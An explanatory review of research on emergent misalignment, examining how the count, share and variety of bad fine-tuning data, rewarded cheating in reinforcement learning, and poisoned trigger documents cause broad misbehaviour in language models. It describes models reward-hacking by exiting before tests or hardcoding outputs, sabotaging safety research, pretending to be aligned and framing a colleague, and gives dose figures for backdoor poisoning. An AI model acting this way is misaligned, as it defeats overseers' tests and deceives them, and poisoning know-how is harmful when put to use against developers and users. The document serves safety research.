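# How the amount and variety of rule-breaking training data affect broad misalignment in AI models

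## What do the dose and the response mean in these experiments?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They further trained GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant provides code with a security hole, without warning the user. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it also began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming.

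As a control, Betley and colleagues also trained on the same vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wants it for a security course. Most of the broad misbehaviour went away. The two training sets contain nearly the same text, so the insecure code can't be the whole cause. The intent that the examples imply seems to matter too.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts a bad answer as emergent misalignment only if the prompt and the bad content both fall outside the training domain, and the answer reflects a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of competence. A model that was trained to give bad medical advice and then gives more of it does not qualify, because it is doing what it was trained to do.

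Researchers have since produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, money, car repair and other subjects. This raises the questions of how much bad data it takes and whether good data protects against it. The dose is how much rule-breaking data goes into the training, and the response is how often the model then misbehaves on unrelated questions. Studies measure both in different ways, which accounts for some of the apparent disagreements between them.

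### Fine-tuning, adapters and seeds

Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The training program processes a few examples at a time, called a batch. It calculates how to change the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the replies in the batch more probable, then makes a small change in that direction. Each such change is one step, and one pass through the whole set is an epoch.

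Many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter instead. The adapter consists of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, added beside a weight matrix *W* so that the model computes with *W* + *s·BA*, where *s* is a fixed scaling factor. The rank is the inner dimension that *B* and *A* share. A square matrix 5,120 numbers wide holds about 26 million weights, while a rank-32 adapter for it holds about 328,000. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) use a typical set-up in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They train rank-32 adapters on two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, using 5,400 of 6,000 examples and holding back the other 600 for testing.

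Chance affects training in at least two ways, because the adapter starts from partly random numbers and the examples are shown in a random order. A random seed fixes both, so two runs on identical data with different seeds produce somewhat different models. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models for each of their data-filtering conditions, combining four starting points with three orders. Kaczér and colleagues report single runs on their misalignment datasets, as do Domingues and colleagues for all 104 of their fine-tuned models. A gap of a point or two between single runs could easily be due to chance.

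### How an answer becomes a number

The usual scoring procedure comes from Betley and colleagues. Researchers ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and sample many answers to each. A second language model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100, separately for alignment with human values and for coherence. The misalignment rate is the percentage of answers that score below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf explains that the coherence minimum keeps degenerate text from counting as misaligned.

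The misalignment rate depends on which answers are counted. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) excludes incoherent answers, refusals and answers that consist of code before calculating the rate. In one experiment by Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a model gave 1,200 answers, of which 918 were coherent and 54 of those misaligned. That is 5.9% of the coherent answers and 4.5% of all answers. Bad training data also tends to make models less coherent, so the denominator can shrink as the dose grows. In Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model, training on insecure code raised the proportion of incoherent answers from about 1% to 19%.

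Small changes to the cut-offs can greatly change the measured rate of misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) sets the coherence floor at 70. For a model trained on bad legal advice, Gupta and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 26.9% when a score of exactly 30 didn't count as misaligned and 42.0% when it did. The gap is large because judges tend to give round scores, so many answers score exactly 30. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, avoids this problem because the result is rarely a whole number. With that method, the rate was 32.7% under either rule.

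Changing the judge moves the rate as well. For a model trained on harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, Gupta and colleagues got anything from 3.7% to 12.9% out of the same answers, depending on the judge and the treatment of the boundary. Other groups have changed the scale or the standard. Paulo and colleagues score from 0 to 9 and count anything below 3. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, use a stricter grader that looks for malice towards humans or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. A model that merely says it would like more power doesn't count for them. (Nadaf mostly sidesteps the judge by measuring how probable the model finds a ready-made bad answer compared with a good one.)

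The misalignment rate also depends on the questions, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were asked. Betley and colleagues used a short list of 8 selected questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would wish for, and a longer list of 48 that they had registered in advance. According to Nadaf, the same insecure-code training gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the 8 and 6% of the time on the 48. The short list contains questions that show the effect well, so it is useful for testing whether the effect exists, but it overstates how often the model would misbehave on a broader range of questions. Later studies use the 8, the 8 in three formats each, or selections of 44 or 72.

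The rate on the 8 questions reflects the overall size of the change in behaviour fairly well. Across their 104 fine-tuned models, Domingues and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.84 between this rate and the average change on a much larger test of eight separate behaviours. The rate is worse at showing which behaviours changed. Models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on the 8 questions, averaged over eight open models, while their discriminatory answers rose by 18% of the gap between the starting rate and 100%.

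A low rate also needs a baseline, because a rate of a few percent can arise without bad data. The model with the unpopular tastes saw nothing harmful in training, yet it scored 5.9% on Gupta and colleagues' preferred measure. Insecure code, in the smaller model of Kaczér and colleagues, scored 4.0%, but the models and the training differ, so the comparison doesn't show that insecure code is harmless. The best baseline is a second model trained on matched good data, meaning good examples with the same task and format as the bad ones. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, secure code gave 1.3%, and good medical advice gave 0.0% where bad medical advice gave 19.8%. The medical difference is hard to attribute to anything but the bad advice. The difference for code is much weaker evidence, and it rests on one run for each condition.

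For these reasons, rates from different studies shouldn't be plotted on one curve. Comparing doses within a study is safer, because the judge, the cut-offs and the questions stay the same.

### Five things that go by the name of dose

The simplest measure of dose is the count, the number of distinct rule-breaking examples in the training set. The share is that number as a percentage of all training examples. Repetition is how many times the model goes through each example, and the number of steps is how many times the weights are updated. Variety is how many kinds of rule-breaking the set contains. For example, 6,000 bad examples could all concern car repair or be split equally among cars, health, law and money, with the same count, share and number of steps.

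The number of training steps is the total number of examples times the number of passes, divided by the batch size. The table shows this for five imaginary training sets with a batch size of 4.

| Training set | Bad examples (count) | Good examples | Share | Passes | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad | 6,000 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1,500 |
| Replacement | 1,500 | 4,500 | 25% | 1 | 1,500 |
| Small bad set | 1,500 | 0 | 100% | 1 | 375 |
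| Small bad set, repeated | 1,500 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 1,500 |
| Addition | 6,000 | 18,000 | 25% | 1 | 6,000 |

Suppose the all-bad set produces a high misalignment rate and the replacement set a low one. The rate could have fallen because 4,500 bad examples were removed or because 4,500 good ones were added. This comparison can't separate the two explanations, since the number and share of bad examples fell together. Training on the small bad set alone would help, because it has the same 1,500 bad examples and no good ones. But that run has only a quarter of the steps, so a low rate might just mean that training stopped early. Going through the small set four times restores the steps, but repeating one example four times is not equivalent to training on four different examples.

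Paulo and colleagues trained models on subsets of a dataset of 5,900 pieces of bad advice, with no good data, so the share of bad data stayed at 100% while the number of examples fell. A single pass through 1% of the data, 59 examples, had little effect. When they repeated the data to match the original number of training steps, the 59 most influential examples restored most of the effect, while the 59 least influential produced almost none.

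That last contrast raises a problem for every measure of dose, because some examples affect misalignment much more than others, and a count at best averages over them. When Paulo and colleagues trained on the full set of bad career advice, the misalignment rate was about 45%. Removing a random fifth of the data hardly changed the rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%, even though less bad data remained.

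Most of the evidence on mixtures comes from two designs. A replacement design keeps the size of the training set fixed and replaces bad examples with good ones. Wang and colleagues did this with sets of 6,000 examples, using correct answers from the same domain. An addition design, or interleaving, keeps all the bad examples and mixes in extra good ones. Kaczér and colleagues kept their 5,400 bad examples and added between 1% and 50% of ordinary instruction-following data. Adding 5% means adding 270 examples, which leaves the share of bad data at about 95%. By the same calculation, even adding 50% leaves it at two thirds.

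So a dataset with "5% good data" in an addition experiment is mostly bad, while one with "5% bad data" in a replacement experiment is mostly good, and a result from one kind of experiment can't substitute for a result from the other. Replacement experiments are useful to a developer deciding how carefully to clean a dataset of a given size. Addition experiments are useful when a developer can't remove the bad examples, perhaps because a customer supplied them, and wants to know what to add.

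Two training methods vary the setting of the bad behaviour, which none of the five measures captures. Inoculation prompting trains a model on bad behaviour under a prompt that requests or permits it, to keep the behaviour from spreading to other prompts. For instance, Kaczér and colleagues put an instruction before their bad examples telling the model that it is an evil, malicious assistant. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method in training frontier models.

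Emergency-exception training uses examples in which the model breaks a rule it normally follows, with an emergency as the supposed justification. For example, a developer might take an assistant that never reveals a user's address and train it to give the address to an ambulance crew.

### What a measured zero means

Many of the most reassuring results in this field come from samples with no misaligned answers, but the true rate could still be above zero. Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer with probability *p*, independently each time. The chance of seeing none in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%, which is roughly 3/*n* when *p* is small.

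Dubiński and colleagues ask each model the 8 questions 100 times, which gives 800 answers. If all 800 are fine and the answers are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of misbehavior is 3/800, or about 0.4%. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand answers would still give 800 fine answers about 45% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 fine answers.

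*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines the same problem for safety tests in general. It finds that a modest test that turns up no harms is quite informative about common harms but nearly worthless for rare ones. If the harm rate is 1%, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of finding no harms below 5%. But finding none in 520 prompts only slightly lowers the odds that the true rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05%, multiplying them by 0.77, where a factor of 1 would be no evidence.

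The 800 answers consist of 100 answers to each of 8 questions. They are not independent, because a model that answers a question well once will probably answer it well again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from all possible questions, so collecting more answers per question reduces the randomness in the answers but not the randomness in which questions were chosen. In one reading test with groups of questions about the same passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

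The design effect, a standard formula that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language-model tests, gives a rough idea of the size of this problem. It equals 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same question. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives a rough number of independent answers. If *ρ* is 0.01, the 800 answers count as about 400 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.7%. If *ρ* is 0.1, they count as about 73, and the bound is about 4%. In the extreme case, every question always gets the same kind of answer, so there are only 8 observations, and finding no misbehaviour is compatible with misbehaviour on up to 31% of questions.

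These values of *ρ* are illustrative. The real value can't be estimated from an all-zero result, because the data don't vary. Any such bound also doesn't cover prompts of a different kind from those on the list. Dubiński and colleagues found models that scored zero on the standard questions but misbehaved when the prompt resembled their training data.

Repeating the test on models trained from three seeds reduces the effect of chance in training, but the test still uses the same 8 questions. A longer list of questions would help. With one answer to each of 3,000 different questions, the design effect is 1, and finding no misaligned answers would rule out a rate of 0.1% for questions of that sort.

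## How many rule-breaking examples does it take?

A few hundred pieces of bad advice can be enough to make a model broadly misaligned. The most direct evidence comes from Paulo and colleagues, who trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on smaller and smaller portions of their dataset of bad career advice. Before this training, more than 95% of the model's answers counted as aligned.

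Training on a random 5% of the advice, about 295 examples, produced a slightly higher misalignment rate than training on all 5,900, which gave a rate of about 45%. Training on 1%, about 59 examples, had little effect. For this model and this advice, the minimum needed to cause broad misalignment is therefore between 59 and 295 examples, if the model sees each example once. Above that range, the rate stays flat or falls slightly as examples are added, so deleting nine tenths of the full set at random would probably not have made the model safer.

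### Some examples do much more than others

The figure of 295 applies to randomly selected examples. When Paulo and colleagues chose the 5% deliberately, one selection gave a misalignment rate of about 60% and another gave about 20%. Both used the same number of examples, share of bad data and number of training steps.

They made these selections with influence scores. An influence score estimates how much the model's misbehaviour would change if one training example carried slightly more weight. Training searches for weights that minimise the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the replies in its training set. Giving one example more weight moves that minimum a little, and the move changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. In symbols, the influence of an example is

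d*φ*/d*w* = −∇*φ*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*ℓ*

Here *w* is the weight on the example, *ℓ* is the loss on it, and *φ* is the tendency to give misaligned answers. The gradient ∇*ℓ* is the direction in which the loss on the example rises fastest, so the minus sign reverses it to improve the fit. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Multiplying by its inverse lets the model's parameters move more in directions where the total loss is flat, and less where moving would worsen the fit to the other examples. The gradient ∇*φ* converts this movement into a change in *φ*.

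To estimate ∇*φ*, Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each test question from the misaligned model and scored them. They then compared each score with the average for the same question, so that features all the answers share, such as being in English, mostly cancel out. Because *H* is too large to compute directly, they either approximated it with EK-FAC or left it out and measured the angle between the two gradients. Leaving it out is faster and worked nearly as well.

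Influence scores are only predictions, so the researchers checked them by retraining. They divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained models on each group. Models trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower. The groups in between mostly followed the predicted order. The researchers had computed the scores from the same 44 questions they used to test the models, which could have made the check circular, but scores computed from half the questions predicted the results on all 44 about as well.

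The influential examples are hard to recognise by reading them. In one of the most influential, a digital strategist asks about marketing courses, and the assistant recommends avoiding all formal education and posting on social media at random. In one of the least influential, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced certification, and the assistant recommends a free course for beginners. The first answer is more blatantly wrong, but that seems to explain only part of the difference in influence. When a judge model rated the examples for wrongness and overconfidence, the ratings correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting examples by rating changed the misalignment rate less than selecting them by influence did.

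Part of the difference may be that the weak examples are less effective at training the model to give bad advice. After training on the least influential fifth, the model gave bad career advice just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full set. The ranking also changes from model to model. For car advice, most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 between their scores, and for career and education advice some pairs had negative correlations. Scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A developer therefore can't remove the dangerous examples once and reuse the filtered dataset for every model.

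### Number of examples or length of training?

Comparing the runs on 59 and 295 examples doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. Paulo and colleagues used a batch size of 16, so one pass through the data takes 4 steps with 59 examples and 19 with 295. They also raised the learning rate, which scales the size of each step, to its maximum over the first 10 steps. If they kept that schedule for the small sets, the run on 59 examples ended before the learning rate reached half its maximum. The sum of the learning rates over all steps would then be roughly ten times as large for the run on 295 examples, which had only five times as many examples.

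The runs described earlier, which repeated the data to restore the original number of steps, remove this problem. In those runs, the model trains on each of the 59 examples about 100 times. The 59 most influential examples restored most of the misalignment, but the 59 least influential did not, even with this much repetition. So 59 examples can be enough if they are the right ones. A typical set of 59 would presumably restore an amount somewhere in between.

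Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tracked how misalignment developed during training. They trained 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code with a batch size of 128, so one pass through the data took 43 steps. They saved copies during training and compared each with a model trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, and a model counted as misaligned if its average was significantly worse than that of its secure-code counterpart.

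Only seven runs, from five models, ended up misaligned by this standard. The two models that did so on two seeds were both among the largest. In those seven runs, the last copy without a significant difference came between steps 8 and 36. By then the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, and at least 90% in five of the seven runs. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment comes from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and that stopping early usually avoids it.

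Steps 8 to 36 only approximate when misalignment began. For each run, Schreiber and Goldstein took the latest copy whose difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant. That copy could already have a difference too small to reach significance. A single non-significant result that occurred by chance late in a run would also make the apparent safe point later.

The experiment doesn't separate the number of examples from the number of steps either. Every step used 128 new examples, so a model had seen 1,024 examples at step 8 and 4,608 at step 36. The late misalignment could have come from the extra steps or the extra examples.

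OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers copies of a model from partway through training, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate to 0.03 times the default instead. The gap in misalignment between the insecure-code and secure-code models shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, a fall of 76.5%, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. They tried only one reduced rate, but the same kind and amount of data produced about a quarter of the misalignment when each training step was smaller. The number of examples alone therefore can't determine how misaligned a model becomes.

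### Does stopping early avoid the problem?

The strongest evidence against relying on early stopping comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's own experiments with reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned on the same test. For 11 of them, the last safe copy came between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe copy. By then, the 11 models had made on average only 38.6% of their eventual progress, and none had reached 90%. If these runs used the same batch size as the coding runs, the last safe copies had been trained on between 128 and 512 examples, close to the range Paulo and colleagues found for career advice.

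Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the contrast to the subject of the data. Bad medical advice overlaps with test questions about safety and harm, so learning the task and failing the test are partly the same thing. They also tested truthfulness, which is further from the medical task, using questions that tend to elicit common false beliefs. Seven models became less truthful, and stopping early worked for four of the six that had any safe copy. The overlap probably explains much of the contrast. However, the two averages are not directly comparable, because the 93% for code measures skill at writing insecure code and the 38.6% for medicine measures the fall in training loss. A model can reach its final score on a skill test while its loss is still falling.

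Even with code, stopping training early sometimes could not preserve truthfulness and still leave the model with useful progress on the coding task. In one run of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, truthfulness began to decline before the model made any measurable progress on the task. In a run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last safe copy had made 5.9% of the run's progress.

An early-stopped model that passes the test may still misbehave when a prompt encourages it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave two models system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) that told them, for example, to be evil. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 45% misaligned answers, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the increase in misalignment. Across three hostile prompts, however,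 the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave 43% to 48%, compared with 21% to 27% for the secure-code version and 52% to 53% for the fully trained one. In that model, most of the increase was already present, and the standard test had not detected it.

### Misalignment and training loss

If neither the number of examples nor the number of training steps determines the response, a better measure might be how much the model has learned from the bad data, which the training loss tracks. This loss is the average of −log *p* over the words or word fragments in the training replies, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each, so it falls as the model gives the bad replies higher probability.

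*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the final loss with broad misalignment in two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and in Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft. In most cases misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, meaning that each equal percentage reduction in the loss brought a similar increase in misalignment. This would explain why a low learning rate reduces misalignment, since a model that takes smaller steps usually fits its data less closely.

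They also looked for a way to learn the task equally well with less misalignment. They trained one of the Qwen models on risky financial advice under several learning schedules, including some in which the learning rate rose and fell repeatedly. Then they looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. With 200 or more test questions, the largest alignment advantage in such a pair was about 4 points or less out of 100. It was 16 or 17 points with only 24 questions, so most of that apparent advantage was noise. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, lower loss tended to come with a lower alignment score (the correlation was 0.84).

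These results count against the idea that a carefully chosen training schedule can teach the task without causing broad misalignment, at least for financial advice. They don't contradict Schreiber and Goldstein's coding results, because scores on a skill test can level off before the loss does. A developer who needs only the skill can stop training when the scores level off, but one who needs the model to imitate the data closely has less room to stop early.

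The loss isn't a complete measure of dose either. It measures how well a model has learned its data, regardless of what the data contain. In Paulo and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on 295 examples had presumably fitted the bad advice less closely than the model trained on all 5,900, but it was slightly more misaligned. Zhang and colleagues also found broad misalignment after training on the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions, although the most down-voted answers caused more.

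### When training rewards cheating

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote or collected the bad examples in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the examples itself by trying tasks. A program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task. The amount of rule-breaking training data is then how often training rewards cheating, which depends partly on how often the model tries to cheat.

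Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in November 2025 that reward hacking can lead to broad misalignment. Their models learned about possible cheats from prompt hints or made-up documents, then practised on coding tasks where the cheats worked, according to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Jose and Stastny report in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that the resulting models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned.

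Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in Llama-3.3-70B with only 103 coding problems. They made the tests incorrect so that models had to cheat to pass them, for example by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs directly into the code. After one pass through the problems, which took 24 steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Misalignment rose as cheating became more common, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

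In this kind of training, the model can miss the cheats entirely. It attempts each problem several times, and an attempt becomes more probable if it scores above the average for its group. When honest attempts always fail, the model learns nothing from a group without a cheat. If each attempt cheats with probability *q*, a group of *k* attempts contains at least one cheat with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With eight attempts, that is about 8% when *q* is 1% and 57% when *q* is 10%. Each rewarded cheat then raises *q*, so a small difference at the start can determine whether the model trains on almost no cheats or a very large number.

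A few examples of cheating can be enough to get a model to learn it during later reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can find the right sum or tamper with the program that checks it. Most of their models didn't learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned those models on 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, of which about 1.2%, or roughly 187, happened to be cheats that had passed the checker. The fine-tuned models still hardly cheated at first, but several learned to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The cheating also spread to other coding tasks, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models became more broadly misaligned.

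Frequent cheating doesn't guarantee broad misalignment. Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models, which consistently learned to cheat but did not consistently become misaligned. Their most misaligned models had average misalignment rates between 4% and 15% over six tests, and most of that usually came from one test, in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague to gain influence. One OLMo 3 7B model framed the colleague 65% of the time but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of the questions from Betley and colleagues' original work. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and became less misaligned than its baseline.

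How a model interprets cheating also seems to matter. When Jose and Stastny used inoculation prompts that described cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but scored about as well on alignment as models that never had. When they instead began by training models on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable, the models later became more misaligned than those that learned to cheat without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 without them, although both groups cheated nearly every time.

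Neither replication tested intermediate rates of rewarded cheating. Jose and Stastny only compared tasks that the model could exploit with tasks that it could not. A proper dose experiment would make the loophole available in, say, 1%, 10% or 50% of the tasks and count each model's rewarded cheats.

### Why 250 documents can install a backdoor

The best-known minimum count in this area comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts harmful documents into a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger.

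The number of poisoned documents, rather than their share of the training text, predicted whether the poisoning worked. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100, none did. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

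Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the models continued to refuse.

The poisoning result does not show that 250 bad examples are enough to make any model broadly misaligned. The clean documents didn't contain the trigger phrase, so they never taught the model what should normally follow it, which is probably why adding more of them had so little effect. Tests for emergent misalignment use ordinary questions, and ordinary good examples do show the model how to answer those. The poisoned documents also demonstrate the exact behaviour being tested, whereas emergent misalignment requires the model to generalize from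 car repair or code to subjects that the training data never mention.

Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to learn. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says the result applies to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. Bad training data can also make a model broadly misaligned only when a trigger appears, but the minimum number of examples needed for that is a separate question.

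Khalifa and colleagues contrast their puzzle results with the backdoor finding. They built training sets of 2,000 solutions in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Models trained with 5% were the slowest to start cheating in later reinforcement learning, and two of the three also cheated less in the end. Because cheats replaced other solutions, their number rose along with their share, from 100 to 200 and 400, and could explain the pattern equally well. Khalifa and colleagues credit the share alone, because the total number of solutions never changed.

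### Why the minimum counts differ

For each experiment, the table shows the largest dose that had little or no detectable effect and the smallest that had a clear effect. The figures for code and medicine come from saved copies of the models, and the medical figures are based on an assumed batch size of 128.

| Bad data | Effect measured | Too few | Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career advice | Misaligned answers to varied questions | 59 | 295 |
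| Insecure code (7 affected runs) | Worse alignment scores than after secure code | 1,024 to 4,608 | Any later copy |
| Medical advice (11 models) | Worse alignment scores than after good advice | 128 to 512 | Any later copy |
| Cheating solutions, then reinforcement learning | Cheating on the same puzzle | Not found | 100 in most models |
| Documents with a trigger | Gibberish after the trigger | 100 | 250 |

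Batch size accounts for some of the spread in the minimum count, because it determines how many training steps the same examples make. With a batch size of 16, 295 examples make 19 steps, but with a batch size of 128 they make only 3. Souly and colleagues saw a related effect in which models needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them, perhaps because learning a behaviour takes a certain number of successive steps.

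Batch size probably can't explain the difference between code and medicine, because both results come from a single study. Each example of openly bad advice seems to have a stronger effect than an example of insecure code. The harm in the advice is plain from the text, while a security hole can look like an ordinary mistake. The advice is also closer in form to the test questions. The result for the cheating solutions is the easiest to explain, since reinforcement learning amplified whatever tendency they had introduced.

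The number of examples needed also depends on how a study defines an effect. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for a statistically significant drop in an average score, which 720 completions can reveal even when the drop is small. Paulo and colleagues looked at the percentage of clearly bad answers. Even with the same kind of data and the same eight questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time in Betley and colleagues' original experiment and 7.5% of the time in Schreiber and Goldstein's repetition.

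The precision of these estimates also depends partly on which doses the researchers happened to test. Paulo and colleagues tested 1% and 5% of their data, and Souly and colleagues tested 100, 250 and 500 documents. A run with 150 examples would narrow the range in either case.

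## What share of the training data has to be rule-breaking?

Published estimates of the share needed range from 1% to 75%. On the usual test, which counts clearly bad answers to unrelated questions, GPT-4o first becomes misaligned when between 25% and 75% of its training set is bad. The lower figures, 1% and 10%, come from studies that tested other models and measured something else.

### Replacing good examples with bad ones in GPT-4o

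Wang and colleagues wanted to know how much of a dataset a developer would have to verify to avoid emergent misalignment. They fixed the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. For health, they mixed correct advice with subtly incorrect advice, which contains more technical detail than a blatant error and is harder to spot. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong (1,500 of 6,000). For code, even mild misalignment required 75% insecure answers. A persona direction inside the model already responded at 5%, while the misalignment score was still zero. Wang and colleagues warn that these figures are not a lower bound, because data poisoning has worked with much smaller shares.

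Lowering the share of openly harmful advice may be fairly easy. When Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, the safety classifier WildGuard rated a bad example as more harmful than a good one 99.98% of the time. Insecure code would probably be harder to filter out.

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a larger set of replacement experiments on GPT-4o, with 35 training sets of 6,000 examples each. Wrong answers about finance, health, law or code made up 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of each set. Except for code, obvious and subtle errors went into separate sets. A judge model then rated the trained models' answers to general questions from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). The "evil rate" is the percentage of answers that scored 4 or 5.

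| Share of wrong answers | Finance, obvious | Finance, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25% or 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 29.7% | 46.5% | 0% |

The table leaves out health because the published health figures, including the row labels, are a copy of the finance figures. Ouyang and colleagues describe the health results as similar, with noticeable misalignment only beyond 75%.

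The paper contradicts itself about the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data. According to the abstract, it badly damages performance in the trained subject but not moral alignment. The results section describes both effects as insignificant. The discussion reports a tenfold rise in dangerous and misaligned answers, and the conclusion reports a dramatic drop in both performance and safety at just 10%.

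In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, none of the finance, health or law models trained with 10% wrong data gave a dangerous answer, even in its own subject. With 25%, only one answer was dangerous. But the judge rated only 9% of legal answers excellent when the model was trained with 10% obviously wrong data, compared with 78% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. With 75% wrong data, the figure was 5%. Since raising the share from 10% to 75% made little difference, the likelier cause of the drop is fine-tuning itself, which may have changed the style of the answers. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers would show whether this is right, but Ouyang and colleagues used GPT-4o without fine-tuning as their point for 0% wrong data.

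The zeros in the table don't show that the true rate of evil answers is zero. A rate of 2.3% corresponds to one answer in 43 or 44, so each figure seems to rest on about 40 scored answers. Finding no evil answers among 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Ouyang and colleagues may also have raised the threshold by generating answers at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable next word. A model that has learned to begin a quarter of its answers badly would do so about a quarter of the time under random sampling, but at temperature 0 it would always choose the more probable good opening. The results for the law models trained on obvious errors fit this account. These models gave poor or dangerous legal advice 90% of the time when 90% of their training answers were wrong, 41% at a share of 75%, 8% at 50% and 1% at 25%. Since the models at a share of 50%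 rarely showed even the behaviour they had been trained on, it isn't surprising that nothing broader appeared. Wang and colleagues used random sampling, which could be one reason why they saw an effect at a lower share.

### Dishonesty after 1% or 2% bad data

The lowest published threshold is for dishonesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding 1% misaligned data can reduce honesty by more than 20%. The researchers added wrong medical advice to 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples from the Alpaca dataset, without removing any. Their percentages are relative to those 10,000 examples, so 1% means 100 bad examples, and 50% means 5,000, which is a third of the total.

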